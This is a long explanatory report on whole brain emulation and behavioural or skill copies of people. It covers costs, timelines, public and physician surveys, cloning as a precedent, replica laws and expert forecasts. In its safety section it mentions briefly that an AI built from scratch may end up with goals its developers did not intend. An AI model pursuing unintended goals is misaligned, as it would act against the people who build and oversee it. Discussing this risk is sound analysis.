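The steps have to happen mostly in this order, because a test on mice means little without good rules for the neurons, and nobody should scan a person until the mouse emulation works. Together they would take 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic limit is about six months, and its more realistic estimate is more than a year. The fastest schedule would require about $10 billion of equipment.

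The first step is the most uncertain. Researchers would grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, then destroy them to see which molecules had changed. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. Simulating the molecules instead currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, although better algorithms could reduce that cost a lot.

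These figures are a minimum, not a forecast. They depend on companies or governments wanting an emulation badly enough to start at once and being able to obtain tens of thousands of microscopes. They also leave little time to discover whether an emulation that seems normal for a week will go wrong after a year.

Schons is more doubtful about how much AI will help, even before AGI. In a passage the memo quotes, he expects AI to speed up some stages enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a 20-year project consists of 15 years of analysis and 5 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the whole project takes a little over 5 years, which is about four times faster.

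Other people would rather not wait for AI. A researcher known as davidad has proposed a fast uploading project. Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The organiser thought the plan "huge if true". One topic was whether barcoding neurons would delay it.

AI would therefore make emulation much more feasible but remove its main commercial purpose. The first effect could still outweigh the second. If AI made the world far richer, $10 billion might become a modest sum for a scientific institute or a group of people who wanted to be uploaded.

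### What if governments halted AI?

Emulation would face less competition if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. djbinder considers this the best case for investing in emulation, but not a likely one. The memo gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in a way that nothing cheaper could match, and a 10 per cent chance that international politics would then allow a halt:

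0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Both numbers are one person's guesses, so the result is only as good as they are.

The halt would also have to last long enough to build the emulation. If it has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts *T* months is about e^(−*hT*). Suppose an emulation takes 12 months to build and halts last 12 months on average. The halt then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough. According to the memo, spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would save about 0.3 months, which would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

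All this assumes that governments stop AI after it has become good enough to do most of the neuroscience. If they stopped it today, researchers would have to solve the remaining problems with roughly today's tools, and the halt might have to last for decades. A treaty that limited large collections of AI chips could also restrict emulation unless governments exempted it, since one emulation would need thousands of these chips.

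### Would emulations be safer than AI?

Some supporters want emulation because they fear AI. An AI built from scratch may end up with goals its developers didn't intend, while an accurate copy of a decent person would start with that person's values. A project could copy several trusted people, run the copies quickly, and have them work on making AI safe or gradually increase their own intelligence.

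A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that progress in emulation is easier to check than progress in AI safety. People of ordinary intelligence can test whether an emulated mouse behaves like the original, then move on to monkeys. They have no such original to compare with an AI system more intelligent than they are.

The main objection is that a copy with small errors may not keep the person's values. Drugs, sleep loss and minor genetic differences all change how people think and feel. djbinder thinks that an upload with slightly wrong rules for its neurons might be "effectively drunk or insane". Making the copy more intelligent would be a much larger change, and nobody could be confident that the person's character would stay the same. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy after waking without a body and with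 enormous power. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion worries about a society where a few enhanced uploads have far more power than everyone else, since very unequal societies have seldom treated their weaker members well.

The memo also claims, less convincingly, that people can see inside language models much better than they could see inside an emulation. Researchers could read every number in an emulation, just as they can in a language model, and they still understand only part of what the numbers in language models do.

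Cost and timing are bigger problems for the safety plan. Emulations that arrive a year after AGI will be too late to influence how the first AGI systems are built, unless everybody agrees to wait. The copies would also run at only a few times human speed, so a laboratory could get the same amount of thinking more cheaply by hiring more people.

### The argument that the research does harm

The LessWrong writer who started that discussion goes further and argues that a project aimed at human emulation would probably make the world more dangerous. The project would learn how to reproduce the parts of the brain that make people intelligent long before anyone had a complete and trustworthy emulation, and only the complete emulation would have human values. AI developers could take those parts, enlarge them and train them for their own purposes. Someone might, for example, enlarge a working model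 of a mouse's cortex many times and train it until it was highly capable but had nothing like human values.

A commenter replied that this hardly matters, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. If governments banned AGI research, the commenter would still consider emulation the safest thing to fund. The writer answered that "WBE research is AGI research", and that it would quietly undermine any ban. The supporters' plan also assumes that a human emulation could do important things that AI still can't. If so, a project that nearly succeeded would put those abilities into a computer for the first time, where AI developers could copy them.

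djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, judging by how little neuroscience has contributed to recent AI. This is a good reason not to worry about a typical grant. It doesn't really answer the harm argument, which concerns a project that gets most of the way to a human emulation, something neuroscience has never done.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion agrees that a full emulation project would be dangerous but strongly supports mapping connectomes. The participant argues that a complete map would mainly shed light on the thousands of small groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Scientists now describe only about ten of these groups a year, and knowing how they work might help developers build AI that cares about people. The map would reveal little more about how people learn,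 in this view, because researchers have already studied the repeating circuits of the cortex in thousands of small experiments. The same participant doubts that anyone could copy a brain without understanding it, noting that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in its circuits.

The dispute affects whether emulation gets built, because the field depends heavily on donors and public funders. People who worry about AI are among the most willing to fund such a distant and unprofitable project. If the harm argument persuades them, they will keep funding brain maps but not emulation.

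### Why skill copies are different

Skill copies run on ordinary AI models, so they don't have to compete with AI on cost. Giving a leading model a 10,000-token skill file costs 8 cents at TecAdmin's price of $8 per million input tokens. When a better or cheaper model appears, the owner can load the same file into it.

Better models can still make a skill copy pointless, because the copy is useful only for what it adds to the model. Suppose a model makes the right choice in 70 per cent of an engineer's code reviews without her file and 85 per cent with it, a gain of 15 points. If next year's model gets 92 per cent right without the file and 95 per cent with it, the copy has improved, but the file adds only 3 points. A similar effect may explain why Kassis's files made no clear difference to the agent's choices in new scenarios.

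Ordinary AI is most likely to make copying unnecessary for skills that many people share and have written about. The supporter of connectomics in the same discussion calls language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know", using "emulation" loosely. A model trained on thousands of guides to contract law gains little from one more lawyer's general advice. But somebody has to give it the information that a certain client always rejects a certain clause, or that a harmless-looking change brought down the company's servers three years ago. Firms will therefore have a reason to record private and local knowledge even if AI becomes better than any of their staff at general reasoning.

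A firm may not need to copy its experienced employees to keep what they know. It could keep a searchable record of its clients, decisions and past mistakes, and let an ordinary AI system use it. That would preserve much of what the firm loses when an experienced employee leaves.

Behavioural copies face less competition from more intelligent AI, because their buyers want the answers particular people would give, including their mistakes, rather than the best answers. But when Park and colleagues repeated their analysis, they found that using a more intelligent model doesn't automatically improve these copies.

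## Do people want to be copied, and would societies allow it?

Ordinary AI can't replace a particular person, so demand for copies of people depends on human motives. Supporters point to fear of death, attachment to the dead, curiosity and ambition. Sceptics point to disgust, fear of being replaced, and doubt that a copy would be the same person. Researchers have tested some of these claims by asking people about mind uploading, or about cryonics, the storage of bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them.

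### Who approves of uploading?

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants, 268 in the United States and the rest in Finland. Everyone read a short story based on Moravec's idea of replacing a brain piece by piece. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each one to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

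Finnish participants judged the scientist about equally harshly whether he moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. But only about 40 people read each version of the story, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

The participants' own attitudes mattered more. People who cared strongly about moral purity were more likely to condemn the scientist in all four studies, and science-fiction fans were more likely to approve. The last two studies also measured sensitivity to sexual disgust, and people who were more sensitive to it were more likely to condemn the scientist. In a sample recruited mostly from Finnish student associations, these three traits together explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in approval. Most participants didn't find the story revolting. The average disgust rating for the scientist's actions was between 2.7 and 2.9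 on a scale from 1 to 7. Disgust therefore helps explain who objects, but it doesn't seem to be a barrier for everyone.

There is only weak evidence that people who fear death are more accepting of mind uploading. In the one study that measured this, people who were more anxious about death approved slightly more, but the link faded once the researchers accounted for disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. But they say that higher scores on their suicide scale mean more approval of suicide, which would mean that people who condemn it were less accepting of uploading.

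A later survey of 1,007 people provides some indirect evidence about ambition. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) reports that approval of mind upload was higher among people with Machiavellian traits (a readiness to manipulate others for their own ends) and among those who would sacrifice one person to help many.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) used the same participants to study religious belief. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91, close to neutral, among believers.

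All these studies measured whether people would tolerate uploading, not whether they wanted it. Participants judged somebody else's decision after reading that the procedure had worked, whereas a real customer would have no assurance that it would.

### Would the copy be you?

Philosophers have thought more than most people about whether a person would survive being copied, and most of them doubt it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. About 1,000 answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Many more answered a similar question about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact replica from new matter.

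| What happens to the person? | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| A teletransporter rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

One reason to doubt that a person would survive uploading is that a computer could run two copies of the same emulation. Both would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people, so it is hard to see how each could be the person who was scanned. The usual reply is that surviving means having one's memories and personality continue, and that two continuations are better than none. In the same survey, 43.7 per cent of philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity, while 19.1 per cent favoured a biological one. Some who favour the psychological view must still doubt that uploading would preserve what matters, perhaps because they doubt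 that a program could be conscious.

Even a guarantee of survival wouldn't persuade everyone to be copied. Of the philosophers, 44.9 per cent said they would choose immortality and 41.3 per cent said they would not.

How far would these doubts reduce demand? It depends on what the customer has to give up. Suppose that a person has *y* years left to live, could live *L* years as an upload, and thinks that there is a probability *p* that the upload would be them. If they value all years equally, a scan that kills them is worthwhile when:

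*p* × *L* > *y*

If *p* is one in four, a patient with six months to live would need only two years as an upload to break even, while a healthy person with 40 years left would need 160. Someone whose brain is scanned after a natural death gives up money but no years of life. Doubts about identity should therefore deter healthy people much more than the dying.

They would also do little to prevent the labour market that Hanson describes, which needs only a few dozen talented volunteers. Some people might volunteer without expecting to survive. A founder might want a copy to keep running the company, and a dying parent might want one to help raise a child.

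### What people do about it

Because companies already sell cryonics, researchers can compare what people say about it with what they do. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) analysed 1,478 responses from July 2020. Twenty per cent of respondents said they hadn't signed up but were interested. Six per cent said they intended to have their bodies preserved, but 81 per cent of this group had done nothing to formalise the decision. The remaining 17 people, about 1 per cent of the sample, had taken at least a small step, such as telling their family.

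The real figure for the whole population is far lower. If 6 per cent of America's roughly 260 million adults intended to be preserved, that would be more than 15 million people. At the time, about 3,100 people worldwide had signed up, or one for every 5,000 of those 15 million. Cryonics organizations had preserved about 400 people since 1967.

Part of the gap comes from the sample. Gillett and colleagues recruited people through online classified ads that mentioned "brain freezing" and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card. The ads probably attracted people who were already curious. All three researchers also worked for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes the field. But a biased sample can't explain most of a 5,000-fold difference, which must come mainly from how easy it is to tick a box on a survey.

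When asked why they hadn't signed up for preservation, 49 per cent of respondents said they had never thought about it before, 39 per cent said it was too expensive, and only 5 per cent mentioned social stigma. Prices ranged from about $25,000 to $300,000, and 37 per cent said they would be much more likely to sign up if preservation cost the same as cremation.

The survey suggests that curiosity about the future motivates interest in cryonics more than fear of death does. People who wanted to see what the future would be like were somewhat more interested in cryonics, while those who said that death frightened them were no more interested than anyone else.

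Attachment to other people leads mourners such as Colin, the student who built an AI version of his father, to want copies of the dead. But it also makes people reluctant to wake up alone. The most common worry about cryonics, shared by 45 per cent of respondents, was that their loved ones wouldn't be there.

Willingness can also disappear when a procedure becomes a real prospect. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes a programmer with a degenerative muscle disease who volunteered for the first human head transplant but later withdrew and got married.

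Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has ever revived a cryonics patient, so low sales show only that few people will pay for an unproven procedure. A working upload might sell much better. Even if only one in 10,000 of the roughly 60 million people who die each year chose it, it would have 6,000 customers a year.

A few prominent people are already interested. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of the brain preservation company Nectome, according to an article on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. But he was only the 25th person on the list.

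### What doctors think

Doctors could make brain preservation much easier or much harder to get. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. They described a patient whose brain is preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with its synapses and important molecules intact. They asked how likely the brain was to still hold enough information about memory and personality for revival to be possible one day. The median answer was 25.5 per cent.

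That figure is surprisingly high for such a speculative idea, but the question assumed almost perfect preservation, which real patients seldom get. When the researchers asked more generally whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 27.9 per cent of the doctors found it plausible and 47.0 per cent implausible. Two of the three researchers belong to organizations that work on brain preservation.

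The doctors were more willing to help than these estimates suggest. About 71 per cent would allow a dying patient to receive a drug that prevents blood clots, purely to improve the preservation. They were more divided on whether it should be legal to start the procedure before the heart stops in patients who have chosen assisted dying, with 44.3 per cent in favour and 28.8 per cent against.

The public may be tolerant too. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* surveyed 249 people and found that 86.7 per cent would treat cryopreservation as a personal choice if it met high medical standards. Only 4 per cent of the American internet users wanted to ban it, although 14 per cent thought that most other people did.

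People may accept what someone does with their own body after death, such as having their brain frozen, and still object to what a copy does to others, such as competing for their jobs. The workers who signed Meta's petition or used tools to hide their skills were reacting to the prospect of being replaced, and cheap emulations would probably provoke a much larger reaction.

### Why nobody has confirmed a cloned person

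Human reproductive cloning shows that a society can stop a technology for copying people, or at least delay it for a long time. In July 1996, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Many people expected cloned humans to follow. Bostrom (2001) wrote in *What I think about human cloning* that human clones would exist in the near future, and that "there is no doubt about it". A quarter of a century later, nobody has confirmed that a human clone exists. In 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby, but it never produced any evidence.

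The risk to children was a powerful deterrent to cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In January 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. They placed 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. A person who wanted a copy of themselves would need to use adult cells. When the scientists placed 181 embryos made from adult cells in 42 surrogates, two babies were born and both soon died. A doctor who got similar results with women would face ruin and probably prison.

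Demand was also weak. Morales (2009) explains in *Psychological and Ideological Aspects of Human Cloning* that a clone is in effect a much younger identical twin. Even twins who grow up together have different experiences and personalities, and a clone would share none of the original's memories, so cloning wouldn't help someone who wants to live on or get a particular person back. Couples who want a child can usually turn to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), donated eggs or sperm, or adoption. Bostrom himself thought cloning would matter only to a small number of parents and their children.

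More than thirty countries also banned reproductive cloning within a few years of Dolly's birth. But bans can't be the whole explanation, because the United States never passed a federal one. The House of Representatives approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate approved neither. Some American states have no ban either, yet no fertility clinic in those states is known to have produced a clone.

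Scientists' norms probably helped prevent human cloning, since a researcher who did it would risk losing funding, colleagues and a licence to practise. But norms don't always hold. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a broad consensus against doing so. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. His technique was easy enough for one determined person with a small team to use in secret.

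Public disgust is harder to assess. Leon Kass, who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, told a government commission in 1997 that "repugnant" and "revolting" were among the words people most often used about human cloning. Laakasuo and colleagues note that he also condemned mind uploading on grounds of disgust. Bostrom replied that such feelings fade, citing the rise in American approval of IVF from 15 per cent in the early 1970s to over 70 per cent. But the birth of a healthy baby in 1978 did much to win people over to IVF, and human cloning has had no comparable success.

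### How far the comparison goes

Each kind of copy resembles cloning in some ways and differs in others.

| | Cloned child | Behavioural copy | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the risk | The child and the surrogate mother | The person copied, and anyone who trusts the copy | The person scanned, and the emulation if it can suffer |
| What the customer gets | A baby with the same genes | An imitation that answers at once | The person's memories and skills, if it works |
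| Main alternatives | IVF, donors, adoption | Ordinary AI, letters and recordings | Ordinary AI, behavioural copies |
| Could someone make it secretly? | Possibly, in one clinic | Easily, on one computer | Not the first one |
| Position in late 2026 | No confirmed case | On sale | Not achieved for any animal |

Human cloning is a poor guide to whether societies would allow behavioural copies, because anyone with a person's messages and access to a language model can make one. A ban could keep copies out of app stores, but it couldn't stop a grieving son from making one at home. An obviously injured baby could turn the public against cloning, but the harm from a behavioural copy usually comes later, when it commits someone to a promise or sells something in their voice.

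The comparison with cloning is more useful for emulation, because a first human scan would be too large a project to hide from regulators. The scan would also destroy a brain, and the first attempts would probably fail in ways that might involve suffering. Governments, funders and scientists held back cloning under the same conditions.

Emulation differs from cloning in two important ways. The person scanned would be an adult who could agree to the risk, whereas a cloned child can't agree to anything beforehand. The emulation couldn't agree beforehand either, although it would remember having done so. Emulation, if it worked, would also copy a particular person's memories and skills, which cloning can't do, so people would have a far stronger motive to break a ban.

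### Laws on copying people

Most of the new laws relevant to copying protect a person's face and voice. In the United States, they vary by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice against unauthorised commercial imitation, including by AI. Two California laws took effect in January 2025. One voids vague contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work a performer would have done in person, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. The other requires companies to get permission from a dead performer's heirs or other rights holders before using the performer's digital replica in films or recordings, for up to 70 years after the death.

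The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The right could last up to 70 years after the person's death.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a copyright amendment that would let anyone, famous or not, object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death and would have exceptions for parody and satire.

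These measures would help Li Yao, the video editor whose former employer used an AI clone of her voice in advertisements. They would do little for an engineer whose employer copies her way of reviewing code, because a skill file has no face or voice and the employer can remove her name from it. Legislators could use Californian law as a model and require employment contracts to state exactly how a company may use a copy of someone's skills.

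China regulates the services themselves, under rules on human-like AI interaction that took effect in July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style to interact emotionally with users. It required providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to a machine and to watch for signs of dependence. It would also have barred providers from imitating an elderly user's relatives, which suggests that officials saw replicas of family members as a particular danger.

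That draft mainly covered the people who use a replica, and an office avatar that fills in spreadsheets probably wouldn't count as emotional interaction. The people a replica imitates depend more on China's Civil Code, which protects a person's image and voice against unauthorised use.

Legal protection against being copied without consent is especially weak after death. The European Union's main data protection law doesn't cover the dead, although member states can add their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. California's law on dead performers applies only if the person's voice or likeness had commercial value, so it wouldn't cover most people. China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children or parents sue over misuse of their image. But relatives often order the replica themselves, and if they all agree, there may be nobody left with a right to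 object, even if the dead person would have hated the idea. The messages used to build a replica also contain the words of friends and colleagues, who may never learn that their words were used.

None of these laws was written with brain emulation in mind. For now, the law on death matters more. Preservation companies normally wait until a doctor has declared the client dead, and a destructive scan of a living person would be homicide in most places. Legislators wrote assisted-dying laws for lethal drugs, so starting a scan before death would probably require a new law.

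Courts would also have to decide whether an emulation is property, which its owner could copy, sell or delete, or a person, who might have a right to wages, to privacy and to refuse further copying. Hanson expects copies of the few willing people to multiply until wages fall, but a government could limit how many copies each person may make, which would give investors much less reason to pay for the first scan.

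## What do experts forecast, and how good have such forecasts been?

Most published forecasts put the first emulation of a human brain between the late 2040s and the middle of the next century. Emulation companies promise much earlier dates. Forecasters use different methods and don't always define "emulation" the same way, so a date means little without the assumptions behind it.

### A forecast from 100,000 imaginary futures

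Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, set out his assumptions in unusual detail. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for whatever nobody knows, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. Each run draws values for:

1. the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical models that most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop favoured
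2. the money available for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion
3. the future price of computing, from curves that Sandberg fitted to historical data and that eventually level off
4. the year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years
5. the time from then until a scan succeeds, usually about a decade
6. the time from then until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, which is much more uncertain

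The first three values determine when a project can afford a large enough computer. Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

arrival year = the latest of (computer, scan, neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run the computer becomes affordable in 2048 and serious scanning work begins in 2030. If scanning then takes 12 years (until 2042) and the neuroscience takes 28 (until 2058), emulation arrives in 2058, when the last of the three is ready.

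Of the successful runs, 2.4 per cent produced an emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. But in 20 per cent of all runs, computers never became cheap enough. If those count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data, the median fell from 2064 to 2059, but 51 per cent of runs failed, so the chance of an emulation by 2059 was only about 25 per cent. All these figures also assume that neuroscientists can eventually work out how to interpret a scan.

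Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the curves implied computing costs would permanently stop falling within a few decades, which he called "crazy implausible". In a later version, Sandberg also tried curves without a floor. With these, computers always became cheap enough eventually, but the curves followed the slower long-term trend, so the median moved later, to 2115. The choice of curve alone can therefore shift the forecast by half a century. Sandberg recommends treating the predictions very sceptically, because most of the inputs are his own guesses.

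Computing was the last requirement to be ready in 56 per cent of runs, and neuroscience in 35 per cent. That balance now looks out of date, because renting the 20,000 chips in djbinder's central estimate would cost about $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's largest budgets. If the estimate is roughly right, a well-funded project could already afford the computer, and the date depends mainly on neuroscience, which Sandberg considers the hardest part to predict. He adds that if neuroscience comes last, success could arrive suddenly after years without apparent progress.

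### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 were drawn from the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference.

The survey gives some support to the plan of mapping a brain's wiring. Of the respondents, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, not of molecular details. But only 45.6 per cent agreed that anyone could, even in theory, read a memory from a perfect snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

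The researchers also asked about emulating an animal using its perfectly preserved brain and general knowledge of how its species' neurons behave. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that a brain preserved with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation would then provide enough information for an emulation with the animal's memories. The estimate rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells beforehand.

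Respondents' median estimate of the chance of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain was 41 per cent, but their answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Respondents tended to expect their colleagues to give estimates similar to their own, so many apparently didn't realise how divided their field was.

The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm brain by 2045, a mouse brain by 2065 and a human brain by 2125. For the human brain, the median answer was 2075 for a 10 per cent chance and 2200 for a 90 per cent chance. These dates are rough, partly because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

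Only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the others replied, even though the researchers paid $75 and $20 respectively for completing the survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract emulation enthusiasts in particular. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation". Expertise didn't clearly help, since people who rated themselves as experts on memory, preservation or modelling gave much the same odds of recovering memories as everybody else.

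### Earlier dates from people in the field

In October 2025, Schons gave a much earlier date in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s if funding is generous and there are no major setbacks. His more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human.

In 2026 he added cost estimates, quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. If researchers first succeed with an insect or a young fish, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and the first human emulation to cost tens of billions. He warns that the true costs could easily be ten times higher.

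These figures require costs to keep falling quickly. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the mouse emulation cost $1 billion and the human one $30 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall 40-fold in roughly 13 years, or halve about every two and a half years. That is plausible given how fast mapping costs have fallen.

Schons's optimistic dates also depend heavily on a riskier hope, that an AI model can learn to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Developers would train the model on small pieces of brain for which they had both a recording and a detailed map. Schons calls this approach "speculative and unproven", but the alternative is to record whole living brains neuron by neuron. On current trends, he expects that to become possible in 20 to 50 years for a mouse and perhaps in centuries for a human, if ever.

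In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced that scientists now consider human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. It estimated that complete emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish would take three to eight years. The announcement promotes the report that Schons led and one of the Institute's own scientists helped write, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It also overstates the agreement among neuroscientists. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about a tenth of them put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10 per cent.

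Volunteer forecasters fall between the two groups. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. On a related question, 41 forecasters expected an hour of the first emulation's experience to cost $7,620, with a range of $138 to $381,000.

| Forecast | Year made | First mouse emulation | First human emulation |
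|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, successful runs only | 2014 | Not estimated | 2064 (middle half of runs: 2053 to 2080) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey | 2024 | 2065 (10% by 2045, 90% by 2095) | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) |
| Schons, optimistic | 2025 | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | 2025 | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Not estimated | 2073 |

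### Predictions that have come due

In July 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He said that if they succeeded, they would send a hologram to talk to the audience. The project had begun in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain.

In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The project's largest model that Schons mentions has 4.2 million neurons, which is about 2 per cent of the number in a rat's brain, or one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Blue Brain finished its work in 2024, according to the notes for Prosthetic Gods' podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*.

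Markram also helped start the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and management, and the project later moved away from simulating a whole brain. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities, but no working model of a human brain.

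The Fudan team in Shanghai eventually simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but only after Markram's deadline had passed. The simulation also fell short of the brain he had promised. The team guessed the wiring and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses on average, which Asimov Press puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person. The first prediction looks fairly good if today's language models count, although their developers didn't build them by copying the brain, which Kurzweil had expected to be an important source of the software. The date for uploading hasn't arrived yet, and it is about ten years earlier than even Schons's optimistic date.

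Pessimists have made mistakes too. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was impossible to get the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has since recorded and mapped a sample of about that size from a mouse, although the recordings miss some neurons and the map still contains many errors. Schons remembers finding brain emulation "absurd" in 2023, before he spent a year studying it.

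The record may make optimists look worse than they deserve. Nobody can prove a forecast of 2125 wrong for another century, so the forecasts people can check today are mostly those that predicted the earliest dates. Markram's failure is good evidence against promises of quick success from people seeking funds, but much weaker evidence that 2064 is too early.

### A mouse by 2028?

In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which will be the next important test. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross apparently expects "mind migration" to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN's summary of an interview with him, *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). The summary misspells Eon's name, so it may not report his words exactly.

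Eon's target is very hard to reconcile with other estimates. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain. Gizmodo's *Could this AI-simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* notes that scientists had recently spent nine years mapping part of a mouse's visual system. Even Schons's optimistic date for a mouse emulation is about seven years after Eon's.

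The company could still announce a success in 2028 by using a loose definition. A model of 70 million simple neurons with partly guessed wiring might count as an uploaded mouse by the standard Andregg applied to the virtual fly. For a fair test, Eon would have to state in advance which behaviours the model must reproduce and let another laboratory check whether it does.

### What happens when you multiply the conditions

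*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) identifies four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. Money and legal permission make a fifth condition. Suppose a forecaster gives the five conditions these chances of holding by 2100 and multiplies them:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

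The result is about 10 per cent. But the conditions are connected, since very capable AI, for example, would help with both scanning and modelling. Suppose that science is equally likely to have a fast century or a slow one:

| Condition by 2100 | Fast century | Slow century | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a whole human brain | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Turn the scan into a working model | 70% | 10% | 40% |
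| Run the model on a computer | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Simulate a body and surroundings | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Obtain money and permission | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All five | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The average chance of each condition is unchanged, but the chance that all five hold has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by asking how likely each condition is if the previous ones hold. For example, someone who assumes a successful human brain scan should usually consider the model and the money more likely.

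The list may also leave out other routes. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation* considers tiny probes that would collect data inside a living brain, so a project might not need to slice up a dead one. If some alternative had a 10 per cent chance of working whenever the main route failed, the total would rise to about 33 per cent:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.33

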